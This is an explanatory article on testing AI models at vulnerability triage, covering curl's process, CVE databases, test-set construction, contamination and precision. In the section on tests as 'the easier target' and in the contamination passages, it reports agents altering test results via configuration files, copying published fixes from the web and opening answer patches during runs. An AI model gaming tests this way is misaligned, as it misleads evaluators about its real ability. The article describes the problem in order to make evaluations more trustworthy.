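# Testing AI models on real cybersecurity work: vulnerability triage and related tasks

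## What vulnerability triage is and how AI models are tested on security work

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do, such as read another customer's files or run their own code on someone else's computer. Vulnerability triage means deciding whether a reported vulnerability is real, new, serious and urgent, and who must fix it. Software companies, maintainers of open-source projects and organisations that run the software all do this work, and their queues grew sharply in 2026. This growth has led to interest in testing whether AI models, chiefly large language models with access to software tools, can take over part of the work.

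### One report from arrival to closure

In an invented example, a researcher studying an open-source library that unpacks compressed archives finds that an archive with an overlong file name makes the library write past the end of a block of memory. She writes this up, attaches a twenty-line script that builds such an archive, and rates the flaw "critical". Her report then goes through a process similar to the one at curl, a widely used open-source tool and library for transferring data. Curl's lead developer has written about this process in unusual detail, and *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes its stages in order.

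The report goes into a private tracker that only the security team and the reporter can read. At curl in 2025, that team had seven long-serving maintainers, and one of them replied within an hour on average. In a large company, a product security team or bug-bounty platform staff would read the report first. So far, the record is a dated text with the reporter's claims, the affected version and the script.

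Somebody then checks validity by comparing the reported behaviour with what the software should do. Stenberg notes that people often report strange behaviour in curl that its documentation describes or warns about. Such behaviour probably isn't a vulnerability. Most reports to curl fail at this stage, and the team closes them or moves them to the public bug tracker as ordinary bugs. A comment with the reasons remains and, since October 2026, often a label. Maintainers put "vuln:ASSESS" on any public issue with suspected security implications, and remove it once they have settled on "vuln:NONE", "vuln:LOW" or "vuln:MEDIUM". In the invented case, the documentation sets no limit on file names, so the team continues with the triage.

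The maintainer next tries to reproduce the bug by building the affected version and running the reporter's proof of concept, an input or script that shows someone can trigger the vulnerability. The program crashes, and a memory checker prints the line that made the bad write. The crash log and the exact build go into the thread. If the reporter leaves out the proof of concept, the maintainers have to write one themselves, because it later becomes the test case for the fix.

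The same maintainer searches old reports and recent fixes for duplicates. Matching the wording helps little, because two reporters can reach the same faulty line through different inputs, and two crashes in one function can have separate causes. The maintainer finds a report from the spring about the same function, but its fix dealt only with directory names, so the new report is not a duplicate. Otherwise the team would have closed it with a link to the older one.

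The team and the reporter then agree on a severity. She proposed critical, but they settle on medium because an attacker has to persuade the victim to open the archive and, on most systems, can only cause a crash. In September 2026, curl's maintainers reasoned the same way about a real flaw that could let a malicious server run code on the machine of someone uploading a file. They rated it high rather than critical because an attacker needed, among other things, an upload of about 135 kilobytes, knowledge of the victim's processor architecture and a particular sequence of memory allocations.

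Priority is the decision about when to act, and it is separate from severity. The curl project normally publishes a vulnerability with its next scheduled release, which is at most 56 days away. For the September flaw, the team shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. The tracker records the severity, the reasoning behind it, and the target release.

Routing means finding the person who must fix the flaw. In the invented library, the flaw is in the library's own file reader, so the maintainer of that part gets the ticket and their name goes into the owner field. If the flaw had been in the decompression code, which comes from another project, the report would have gone to that project instead. Routing takes a minute in a small project, but in a company with hundreds of products it can take longer than reproducing the flaw.

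The owner writes a patch, a colleague reviews it, and the commit (the stored change to the code) becomes part of the project's history. The last step is disclosure. The team writes an advisory that explains the mistake, lists the affected versions, identifies the commits that introduced and fixed the flaw, and credits the reporter. On release day, the team publishes the advisory and closes the report.

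The researcher told the maintainers first and published nothing until the fix was out. This practice is called coordinated disclosure, and it allows details to become public after a fix or an agreed deadline. The embargo is the period in which those who know about the vulnerability agree to keep it secret. More people usually learn of it before the embargo ends. For example, about a week before a release, curl's team informs a mailing list for open-source operating systems so that the systems' developers can prepare their own updates. Each additional person who sees the report could leak it, including anyone who wants to use it to test an AI model.

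Keeping vulnerability reports secret also takes effort, and curl now does it for fewer of them. Since 26 October 2026 the project has asked reporters to file low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. Stenberg attributes the change entirely to an "avalanche" of reports. He concedes that it gives attackers a slightly longer window, and hopes that outsiders will help assess and fix the flaws. The formal record still comes out only with the release, so for some weeks anyone can read about a flaw that is not yet in the databases most security teams watch.

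### The public databases and scores

The formal record starts with a CVE, the public identifier given to a disclosed vulnerability; the September flaw in curl is CVE-2026-92392. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the CVE program, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for it. Authorised organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, including curl, assign the identifiers. There were 502 of these authorities at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026).

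A record usually names a weakness class from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of types of mistake. The invented flaw would count as an out-of-bounds write. The record often also includes a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a set of defined ratings into a severity from 0 to 10. curl's team leaves CVSS scoring to others, saying it could not do a good job of it.

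For two decades the others included the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Its analysts "enrich" each new CVE, mostly by adding a severity score and a list of the affected products. Security teams feed these details into the tools they use to find which of their machines need an update. The hospital or bank that runs the archive library then does a second round of triage, separate from the maintainers' own, to decide how soon to install the fix.

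A severity score is not enough for that decision, since it leaves out whether anyone is attacking. Three other aids exist:

- The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue is CISA's list of flaws that attackers have demonstrably used. CISA set it up in 2021.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE an estimated probability that someone will exploit it within the next 30 days.
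- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about exploitation and impact, and the branch ends in an action, such as "act now" or "keep watching", where CVSS would give a number.

US government policy has moved the same way. On 10 June, CISA (2026) ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer lower-risk ones. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive* lists the four criteria: whether the system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the KEV catalogue, whether an attacker can automate the exploit, and how much control a successful attack gives. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw with the worst combination of these. The criteria do not include the CVSS score, and exposure depends on the agency's own network, which no public database describes.

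### The load in 2026

The number of CVEs roughly doubled from 2025 to 2026. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), citing *The Register*, reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. A day later, the public tracker CVE.ICU had 97,664, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. By 4 December, the 2026 total was 114 per cent above that of 2025, according to Help Net Security's *December 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Most of the acceleration came during 2026. Google's threat analysts counted 5,045 disclosures in January and 10,740 in August, according to Greig's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (2026).

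In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, predicted 50,000 CVEs for the year. By June it had raised its forecast to about 66,000, but the actual count passed that figure well before the year ended.

It is unclear how much of the rise in CVEs is due to AI. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of it to AI-assisted searching. Yet VulnCheck could credit only 442 CVEs, about half a per cent of the year's total, to Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model for finding flaws. For the first half of the year, it counted 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery of any kind, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Finders don't have to name their tools, so the true numbers are probably higher. Some of the growth also came from GitHub and VulnCheck expanding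 their cataloguing and filling in old records, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026).

For the people doing triage, the volume of reports matters more than the cause. In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. By April 2026 it averaged one every 20 hours, or more than eight a week, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 18, 2026*, who adds that a heavy load of good reports had replaced the junk of earlier years. Good reports take longer because somebody has to investigate them fully. Unfiltered lists from scanning tools add to the work. In the autumn of 2025, the curl team worked through 809 potential issues from two AI tools. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025* puts the confirmed problems at about 15 per cent, which means the team examined and dismissed nearly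 700 items.

Attackers exploit only a small share of published vulnerabilities. VulnCheck puts it at a steady 1.4 per cent, or 1,363 vulnerabilities by mid-November. CISA's stricter list had grown by 283 that year when NDTV reported on it, or about three for every thousand CVEs. The two bodies require different evidence of exploitation, but by either count, an organisation that treats every serious-looking CVE as an emergency wastes nearly all its effort. Delaying fixes is also risky, because the median time from publication to first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck.

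NIST (2026) announced that from 15 April the NVD would enrich only priority entries, after submissions had risen by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and by nearly a third again in the first quarter of 2026. Its analysts had enriched almost 42,000 CVEs in 2025, a record, but still fell behind. Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists three priority groups: flaws in the KEV catalogue, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in critical software such as operating systems, browsers and identity systems. All other entries, and the backlog from before March 2026, stay in the database with no date for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score where the submitter had already given one.

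Volume is only part of the explanation. According to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), the inspector general of the US Department of Commerce found that NIST had let its enrichment contract lapse in February 2024 and had no strategic plan for the database. The backlog passed 27,000 by the end of 2025. The inspector general also judged much of NIST's scoring superfluous because nearly 80 per cent of submissions already came with a score, so dropping it may matter less than it seems. The missing product lists are a bigger problem, because a company cannot easily match a CVE to its machines without one. That work now falls to the database's users or to software. NIST says it is developing automated systems, and anyone who uses one for triage will want to know how often it is wrong.

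### Three kinds of test

Evaluators, who test AI models inside or outside the companies that make them, have mostly used two older formats. The first is the capture-the-flag puzzle, which comes from hacking competitions. Its author plants a flaw in a small program and hides a string of text, the flag, behind it. A contestant solves the puzzle by submitting the right string, so the grade isn't open to dispute. But the contestant knows from the start that an exploitable flaw exists, which is most of what a triager has to find out.

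A cyber range is a simulated network, with machines, user accounts and sometimes defenders, in which a model attacks or defends over many steps. It tests persistence and planning in ways a single puzzle does not, but the network contains only the defences its builders put there. Infosecurity Magazine reported that, after running Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in a simulation, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute said they "cannot say for sure" whether it could attack well-defended systems.

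A workload-based evaluation takes its cases from work that security professionals actually do. The evaluator might give a model the archive report as the researcher sent it, along with the source code and older reports, and ask whether the flaw is real, whether it is new, how severe it is and who should fix it. The security team recorded that the report was valid, was not a duplicate, had medium severity and should go to the maintainer of the file reader. These decisions serve as ground truth, meaning the evaluator grades the model's answers against them. Puzzles and ranges mostly measure whether a model can break something, while a triage test also includes cases where the reported flaw isn't real.

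### What "realistic" means

People who build these tests often call them realistic, but that can refer to at least four different properties. A test can do well on one and badly on another.

One difference between tests is where their cases come from. Reports sampled from a live queue reflect its mix of valid and invalid reports. At curl, only a small fraction of reports describe real vulnerabilities, and many recent ones depend on sequences of options that no application is likely to use. A test set made up only of published CVEs has no invalid reports, so a model that always answers "valid" would get a perfect score.

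The information given to the model matters just as much. A fair test case includes the original report and the code as it stood when the triager assessed it, but not the later advisory, which would give away the answer. Test-makers can also provide too little information. Maintainers ask the reporter questions and check how they judged similar flaws, and a model that sees only one text can do neither.

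To check a report, a maintainer compiles the code, runs the script, reads the crash log and searches the tracker. A model can do the same only if its harness, the software that gives it tools, instructions and repeated attempts, allows it. Without a harness, the model has to judge the report from its prose, and a confident false report can read as well as a true one.

The consequences of error are the hardest property to reproduce. In an ordinary test, every mistake loses one point, and the model normally answers once without anyone objecting. In live work, dismissing a real vulnerability leaves users open to attack, accepting a false one wastes an evening of volunteers' time, and grading a flaw too high can force an early release. People can also challenge a mistaken decision. If curl refuses an identifier to a genuine vulnerability, the finder can appeal within the CVE program and another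 body will issue it, which is why Stenberg says the project cannot ignore low-severity vulnerabilities. Anyone may also dispute one of curl's public assessments and get it reopened with a good argument.

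## Turning past reports into test cases

To build a workload-based evaluation, a test-maker goes back to the moment when an analyst opened each report and puts the same decision to a model. Suppose a fictional software company has received 1,000 vulnerability reports in two years and wants to make a test out of them. (Evaluators without a queue of their own can start from public reports, such as those on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne.)

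### From the queue to 400 cases

The company first sets aside the 80 reports that are still open, because they have no answer yet and some may describe unfixed flaws. It then draws 500 at random from the 920 closed reports. A random sample roughly preserves the base rate, the share of reports that are valid, which is 25 per cent in this queue. Choosing the best-documented reports would be easier but would include too many valid ones, because valid reports usually lead to a patch, an advisory and a long discussion, while invalid ones often end with a single line. At a project where only one report in twenty is valid, 500 random cases would include only about 25 valid ones. The test-maker could instead take every valid report and a sample of the others, then weight the results to match the true mix.

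For each case, the team restores what the analyst had at the time: the report as the researcher sent it, the attachments, the affected version of the source code, the documentation as it then stood, and the older reports in the tracker. The team can't do this for 70 of the 500 cases, because an attachment has expired or nobody can tell which build the researcher used.

The source code can reveal the answer, because developers usually copy a project together with its git history, the record of every change, and a later change may be the fix. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, list this among the problems they encountered while building a set of 112 historical bugs. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can judge if a flaw in a third-party component is exploitable, avoids the problem by supplying a single snapshot of the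 code with no history. But maintainers look through old changes when they check for duplicates, and a model with only a snapshot can't. Cutting the history off at the date of the report removes the fix and keeps the earlier changes.

Then the team deletes everything that came after the decision, including replies, status labels, the bounty payment, the CVE number and the link to the patch. It also removes smaller clues, such as the word "fixed" in a title that a maintainer edited later. Comments from before the decision stay in, because the analyst had read them too. The team drops 30 cases where it can't separate what was written before the decision from what was written after, for instance because the reporter rewrote the original text after hearing the decision, which leaves 400 cases.

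Removing the answer from a report's text is not enough if the model can look it up elsewhere. Le and colleagues saw agents (models that use tools over many steps) search the web for an issue's number and copy the published fix word for word. The test harness can also leak the answer if it keeps information about the real fix in a directory the model can read.

The company asks four questions about each case: whether the report is valid, which older report it duplicates, how severe the flaw is and which team owns it. It also lets the model name a missing fact, because the analyst could have asked the reporter for it. The instructions given with the questions also affect the score. When Le and colleagues told a model how to build and test each project, the share of its patches that stopped the crash rose by about 20 per cent for C and C++ projects, but far less for Go and Rust, where most projects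 build in the same way. A score is therefore hard to interpret unless the test-maker also publishes the prompt and the list of tools.

### Checking the answers

The tracker already holds a decision for each case, but some of these decisions are wrong. Analysts sometimes close reports because the reporter stopped replying, because the product is about to be retired, or by mistake. Public datasets have the same problem. *SEC-bench* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found errors in up to 71 per cent of the samples in existing vulnerability datasets.

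So two of the company's analysts judge all 400 cases again, without seeing the old decision or each other's answers. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) used this approach to check 72 research papers on language models and security for methodological faults. Two reviewers judged each paper separately and then discussed their differences. If they still disagreed, they took the question to a larger group.

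The company's analysts each call 100 reports valid, and they agree on 320 of the 400 cases, or 80 per cent:

| | Second analyst: valid | Second analyst: not valid |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst: valid | 60 | 40 |
| First analyst: not valid | 40 | 260 |

Part of this agreement would have come about by chance. Two people who each call a quarter of the reports valid at random will both say "valid" in 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25 per cent of cases, and both say "not valid" in 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25 per cent. They would agree on 62.5 per cent of cases without reading anything. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this:

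kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.47 is "moderate", but the table shows that the analysts agreed on only 60 of the 140 reports that at least one of them called valid. Most of their agreement was on reports that were obviously not vulnerabilities.

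Low agreement between analysts also makes a model's score harder to interpret. If two analysts agree in 80 per cent of cases, a model that matches the first analyst at that rate is doing as well as the second. A higher score might reflect better judgement or only a closer match to the first analyst's habits.

A third analyst settles 40 of the 80 disputes, 30 of them as valid, and finds too little evidence to settle the other 40. The company leaves the unsettled reports out of the main score. This makes the test easier than the job, because disputed reports take up much of a triager's time. The company therefore reports the models' answers on them separately.

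### How many cases are enough

The main set now has 360 cases, 90 of them valid. The company publishes 120 so that others can see the format and debug their harnesses. It holds back the other 240, including 60 valid ones, for official scoring. One published benchmark for severity ratings also has 240 reports.

The usual 95 per cent margin of error for a score is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of cases. At 50 per cent accuracy and 240 cases, the margin is 0.063, or about 6 percentage points either way. If one model scores 50 per cent and another 54, the company can't yet tell which is better, although comparing their answers case by case helps somewhat. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases, or 960, which is more than the company has closed.

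The sample is much smaller for some questions. Only the 60 valid cases show how often a model recognises a real vulnerability, so if it recognises half of them, the margin of error is about 13 points. The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. If one reporter submitted thirty similar findings, a model will probably get most of them right or most of them wrong, so the true margin is wider than the formula gives.

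### SEC-bench, an automated version

Few companies can spare analysts for weeks of reconstruction. SEC-bench uses AI agents for most of that work, although it covers reproducing and fixing known flaws, not triage. Lee and colleagues began with 38,201 entries from OSV, an open database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. They found a sufficiently documented bug report for 4,836 of them, then kept the 898 for which they had output from a sanitizer, a memory checker that developers compile into the program.

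Three agents worked on each candidate in turn, while a fourth handed out the tasks and returned inadequate work:

- The builder got the old, vulnerable version to compile inside an isolated container. It succeeded with 81.7 per cent of the candidates.
- The exploiter took the proof of concept from the bug report, or wrote one if there was none, and ran it to see whether the sanitizer reported the expected error. It succeeded in 39.4 per cent of the cases that reached it. Reports often lacked a proof of concept or came with one that no longer worked.
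- The fixer picked the relevant changes out of the developers' commits, or wrote its own patch, and checked that the proof of concept no longer triggered the error. It succeeded in 69.2 per cent of the remaining cases.

Two hundred cases passed all three stages, at an average cost of $0.87. They make up 22 per cent of the 898 candidates and about half a per cent of the original entries.

The paper calls the framework fully automated, but two authors inspected every case. They removed patches that developers had posted in the bug reports but left the rest of the discussion. They also compared the agents' patches with the official ones, and a script then found 17 faulty cases that they had to repair. The automatic check of a fix is still narrow, because it mainly confirms that a known crash no longer occurs. Le and colleagues describe a crash in PHP's range() function that a developer could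 stop by rejecting any mix of numbers and text. That patch passes the older tests, but it breaks inputs that PHP is supposed to accept.

The selection also limits what SEC-bench can measure. All its cases are C or C++ programs with memory errors that a sanitizer can detect, which excludes access-control flaws such as one that lets a customer open another's invoices. Five projects supply 132 of the 200 cases. The agents reconstructed 21 of 34 candidates from mruby, a small interpreter for the Ruby language, but only 2 of 48 from PHP, a much larger codebase where triggering a flaw often takes detailed knowledge of the interpreter. Flaws that are hard to reproduce therefore tend to be excluded, and they are probably hard to triage as well. Every case began as a published vulnerability, so SEC-bench cannot test the first decision in triage, which is whether a report describes a real vulnerability.

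The first scores are now mostly of historical interest. The best results in 2025 on the full set of 200 cases, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were 18.0 per cent for writing a proof of concept and 34.0 per cent for patching. Scores also varied a good deal between runs. When Lee and colleagues ran one combination of model and agent software five times, it averaged 30.0 per cent with a standard deviation of 7.9.

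*SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a harder successor, with 344 flaws from the Linux kernel and from V8 and SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. The model must write a proof of concept without seeing the sanitizer's output, which in the older test could name the faulty function. Selection again removed most of the reports for V8, where 450 high-priority reports yielded 103 cases. GPT-5.5 solved 58.4 per cent of the full set, and the open-weight model GLM-5 solved 3.8 per cent (13 cases).

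OpenAI's own runs gave higher figures. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports 63.1 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 69.8 for a version specialised in security. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 79.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.4 for Astra. The gap of almost five points for GPT-5.5 is about the size of the margin of error on 344 cases, but a different set-up may also explain it. None of these figures is directly comparable with the 18.0 per cent of 2025, because the cases and the information given to the model both changed.

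### Contamination and its remedies

Closed cases used in a test may already be public. If the cases or their answers were in a model's training data, a problem called contamination, the model can repeat a verdict from an advisory without doing any triage. Evertz and colleagues measured the effect by leaking a fifth of the test data into a model's fine-tuning, its additional training for one task. The model's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed flaws and false alarms, rose by about 0.08 to 0.11. Leaking more data raised the score further, almost in proportion.

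With commercial models the effect is much harder to measure, because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. Evaluators usually compare a model's results on cases from before and after its training cutoff. Lee and colleagues did this with 15 SEC-bench cases on each side and two older models, and found no significant difference (p = 0.27). But with 15 cases the margin of error is about 25 points either way, so they could easily have missed a large effect. *PentestEval* (2025), a test of the separate stages of breaking into a system, also found no consistent advantage on older vulnerabilities.

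*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of how well agents weed out false positives from code scanners, also tested whether models had memorised the answers. Three models were given only the name of each test file and asked whether it contained a vulnerability. They were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than chance, so they probably had not memorised the answers by file name, though they could still have remembered the code itself. A stronger check used five projects whose flaws were 10 to 12 months newer than the model's training data, and the agent still reached an F1 of 0.955.

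Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because older flaws might have been in the training data, OpenAI built a second version using 20 vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 per cent on that version. Memorisation may explain part of the drop, but the second version may also be harder. OpenAI warns that some of the 20 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit in the way the test requires.

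The most direct remedy is to use only cases newer than the training data. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a test of finding flaws in Java code, sorts its cases separately for each model into "risky" ones, published before the model's cutoff, and "clean" ones, published after it. Using only the clean cases shrinks the sample. If only 80 of the company's 240 private cases came after a model's cutoff, the margin of error would grow from 6 points to 11. Two models with different cutoffs would also have different clean sets. Publication dates can also be misleading, since curl now discusses its less severe vulnerabilities in public for weeks before the formal record appears. And the newest reports are the most dangerous to leak, because many users have not yet installed the fix.

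A private test set avoids the shrinking sample. In *VEX-Bench*, security experts wrote the labels and did not publish them, so an agent with web access can read about a vulnerability but cannot look up the answer. This takes expert time, and outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test. Running a commercial model also normally means sending the cases to the company that operates it, so after the first run the set's secrecy depends on what that company does with them.

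The third remedy is to renew the test cases regularly. *CTFusion* (2026) takes unreleased puzzles from live hacking competitions, which works for capture-the-flag tests but gives no triage cases. *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates the rebuilding of recent CVEs and uses it to maintain a growing set, LiveCVEBench, which had 190 tasks in 14 programming languages. Its agents took 48 minutes per CVE on average, compared with the 5 to 24 hours that human experts report. In a trial on 454 CVEs from May to December 2025, 66.2 per cent of the results passed a manual check. The 454 were a favourable selection, though, because the filter preferred CVEs with public attack code or patches and marked down those that needed special hardware or proprietary software. Renewal also means that scores from different editions can't be compared directly, because a change may come from the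 model or the new cases.

### When the test is the easier target

Models can also score well without doing the work in ways other than memorisation. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) sorts the weaknesses of security tests into three classes: benchmark vulnerabilities, temporal staleness and runtime uncertainty. The article argues from other people's findings and a fictional test called BrokenBench, and reports no experiment of its own.

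A benchmark vulnerability is a flaw in the test's own software. An agent skilled at finding flaws may find it easier to break into the grading system than to solve the case. The article cites an audit in which agents changed test results through configuration files and could exploit every task in two well-known benchmarks, SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Most test-makers rely on the model's training to prevent cheating. Abdelnabi and colleagues want hardware-enforced isolation and separate access rights for the answers. They also propose canaries, which are random values hidden where an agent has no need to look to solve the case. The fictional company could put a made-up ticket number in a file next to the answer key and distrust any run in which that number appears.

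Isolation can fail too, so the article suggests paying for an attack on the test. The evaluator tells an agent to cheat and gives it a budget, such as $10,000. If the agent can't cheat within that budget, and honest solutions cost less, a high score more likely reflects ability. The article acknowledges that this is no guarantee, and that a stronger model may be able to cheat even if the earlier one couldn't.

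Temporal staleness includes both contamination and the absence of kinds of flaw that have appeared since the test was made. The article compares a good test to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. Evaluators could periodically draw new tasks from vulnerability databases. They could also test agents on live systems, but this risks damaging the systems, and the same conditions can't be repeated. As a compromise, the article suggests keeping one set of tasks stable for comparison over the years and changing another. Models could also write new tasks for other models, but if both have the same blind spots, the tasks won't test for them.

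Abdelnabi and colleagues also suspect that practice on a test's format raises scores even if the model never sees the test's cases. Luo and colleagues report a result consistent with this. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-32B, on tasks generated by their system, and its score on LiveCVEBench rose from 5.3 to 35.8 per cent. Its score on Terminal-Bench, a more general test of command-line work, also rose, from 12.5 to 31.3 per cent, so the model probably gained some real skill as well.

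Runtime uncertainty comes from what happens during a run. A model may take a different path each time, so the article recommends repeating runs and reporting the average, the worst result and the spread. An agent's own code can mislead it. In a triage test, an agent might write a faulty script to check a report, see the script crash and wrongly declare the report valid. A website or database that the agent consults may also contain the answer.

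The article proposes addressing these problems with "introspection": recording the agent's reasoning, commands, file access and network traffic, and checking how it reached its answer. Reasoning alone is weak evidence. *Sifting the Noise* searched 15,636 agent transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found none, but a model can use a memorised answer without saying so. Commands are more informative. In SEC-bench Pro, Lee and colleagues found from the logs that agents with internet access had opened the exact fix for one Linux flaw and downloaded the original proof of concept for another. They discarded those runs and repeated the Linux cases offline.

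## Telling real vulnerabilities from false reports

In a test of validity, a model classifies a vulnerability report or scanner warning, sometimes with access to the code. A triager would label it valid, invalid, duplicate or out of scope. A report is out of scope if the flaw may be real but affects a product or website that the bug-bounty programme doesn't cover. The code can show whether a flaw exists, but the model also needs the programme's rules to determine scope and older reports to identify duplicates. It can't reliably choose among all four labels from the new report alone, and some tests ask only for a yes or no.

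### Precision, recall and the base rate

Recall is the share of valid reports that the model accepts. Precision is the share of accepted reports that are valid. A score on one means little without the other, because a model that accepts every report has a recall of 100 per cent.

Demonstrations of AI bug-finding often don't report precision. The security company AISLE gave eight models the FreeBSD operating system code in which Anthropic's Mythos had found a memory bug, and all eight caught it, according to The Decoder's *the myth of claude mythos crumbles*. Semgrep, which makes a code scanner, points out in *Needles and haystacks* that finding a known flaw again means little unless we also know how many false positives the model reported.

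Precision also depends on the base rate. Suppose a model accepts 90 per cent of valid reports and rejects 90 per cent of invalid ones. In the fictional company's queue of 1,000 reports, 250 are valid and 750 are not. The model accepts 225 of the valid reports and 75 of the invalid ones, so its precision is 225/300, or 75 per cent. In general:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

Here b is the base rate, r is the recall and s is the share of invalid reports that the model rejects. The same model gives very different results in three queues:

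| Valid reports in the queue | Accepted reports that are valid (precision) | Dismissed reports that are valid |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 98% | 41% |
| 25% | 75% | 3.6% |
| 5% | 32% | 0.6% |

A team that receives few valid reports would still find that two out of three reports the model accepts are invalid. Precision measured on one queue therefore can't be applied to another. Recall and the rejection rate for invalid reports carry over better if the reports are about equally hard to judge.

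### When a dismissal is worth the risk

The right-hand column of the table matters most to a team that wants to close reports without reading them. If a review costs one hour and a missed flaw costs 50, then dismissing a report with probability p of being valid has an expected cost of 50p hours. Dismissal is cheaper only when 50p is less than 1, so the chance that the report is valid has to be below 2 per cent. (This assumes that a reviewer would always recognise the flaw. If reviewers miss some too, the threshold is a little higher.)

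If a quarter of the 1,000 reports are valid, the model dismisses 700, and 25 of those are real. Reading all 700 would take 700 hours, but missing the 25 real flaws would lose the team 1,250, so the team should keep reading the dismissed reports. If only one report in twenty is valid, the model is just as accurate but dismisses 860, of which 5 are real. Reading those would take 860 hours, while missing the 5 real flaws would lose only 250, so the team can let the model close the reports it dismisses.

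The figure of 50 hours is only an illustration. For a flaw that exposes millions of customers, it might be thousands of hours, and hardly any report would be safe to dismiss unread. Showing that a model meets even the 2 per cent threshold also takes many cases. If a model dismisses n reports in a test and none is valid, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. To meet the threshold, the model would therefore have to dismiss about 150 reports without a mistake. The company's official test has 180 invalid cases, which is only just enough to provide that evidence.

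### Published reports from HackerOne

The largest of these studies, *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), uses 9,942 reports to 316 programmes on the bug-bounty platform HackerOne. It counts 8,542 of them as valid and 1,400 as invalid, based on the status each programme gave the report when closing it. The researchers set aside a fifth of the reports (1,989) as a test set and trained RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model, on the rest. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek the text of each test report and instructed them to act as an expert reviewer and answer 1 or 0.

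| Model | Accuracy | Valid reports accepted | Invalid reports rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.2% | 91.2% | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek | 78.9% | 84.6% | 43.9% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 88.1% | 95.6% | 42.5% |

GPT-5 classified 82 per cent of the reports correctly, less than the 86 per cent a program would score by always answering "valid". It rejected about 77 of the roughly 280 invalid reports in the test set, but it also rejected about 150 valid ones, so two out of three of its rejections were mistakes. RoBERTa did better, but it was trained on almost 8,000 reports already judged valid or invalid, while GPT-5's instructions included none.

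The fictional company's team would gain little from using GPT-5 as a filter. In a queue like the company's, where a quarter of the reports are valid, GPT-5's error rates would give a precision of about 30 per cent. With one valid report in twenty, precision would be about 6 per cent.

Zheng and colleagues trace most of the errors to two causes. Some reports describe a plausible flaw on a website outside the programme's scope, and others rely on screenshots or videos that the models couldn't see. The prompt also told the models to count reports with the status "Informative" as invalid, although HackerOne programmes use that status for reports that contain something useful but need no action. According to the study's list of rejection reasons, these reports include genuine findings with too little impact and flaws in other companies' components, so a model that correctly classifies such a flaw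 as real is marked wrong.

Examples made GPT-5 much better at rejecting invalid reports. For reports about information disclosure, the most common category, the researchers annotated past reports by hand with the reason for each rejection. They then gave GPT-5 up to three of the most similar past reports with each new report. The share of invalid reports it rejected rose from 29 to 86 per cent, and the share of valid ones it accepted rose slightly, from 87 to 89 per cent. Adding only the programme's list of covered websites made the model worse overall, because it rejected many more valid reports and only a few more invalid ones.

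This gain may be smaller in live work. The method retrieves only very similar reports, and the researchers checked by hand that these described essentially the same issue. In one of their examples, the new report cited the retrieved one. Part of the improvement therefore probably comes from recognising repeats, which helps when many submissions are copies but helps less with a new kind of flaw. With these examples, GPT-5 came close to the 90-and-90 model described above, and it would have the same limit. If a quarter of the reports in a queue were valid, about 4 per cent of the reports it dismissed would be real vulnerabilities.

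The reports are also a poor sample of what triagers receive. Reporters and programmes chose to publish them, and few people have a reason to publish a worthless claim. That may explain why 86 per cent are valid, compared with only a small fraction of the reports curl receives. The invalid reports in the set may be harder or easier to identify than those in a live queue. Some reports have been public since 2018, so the models may have been trained on them, though GPT-5's poor results suggest that this didn't help it much.

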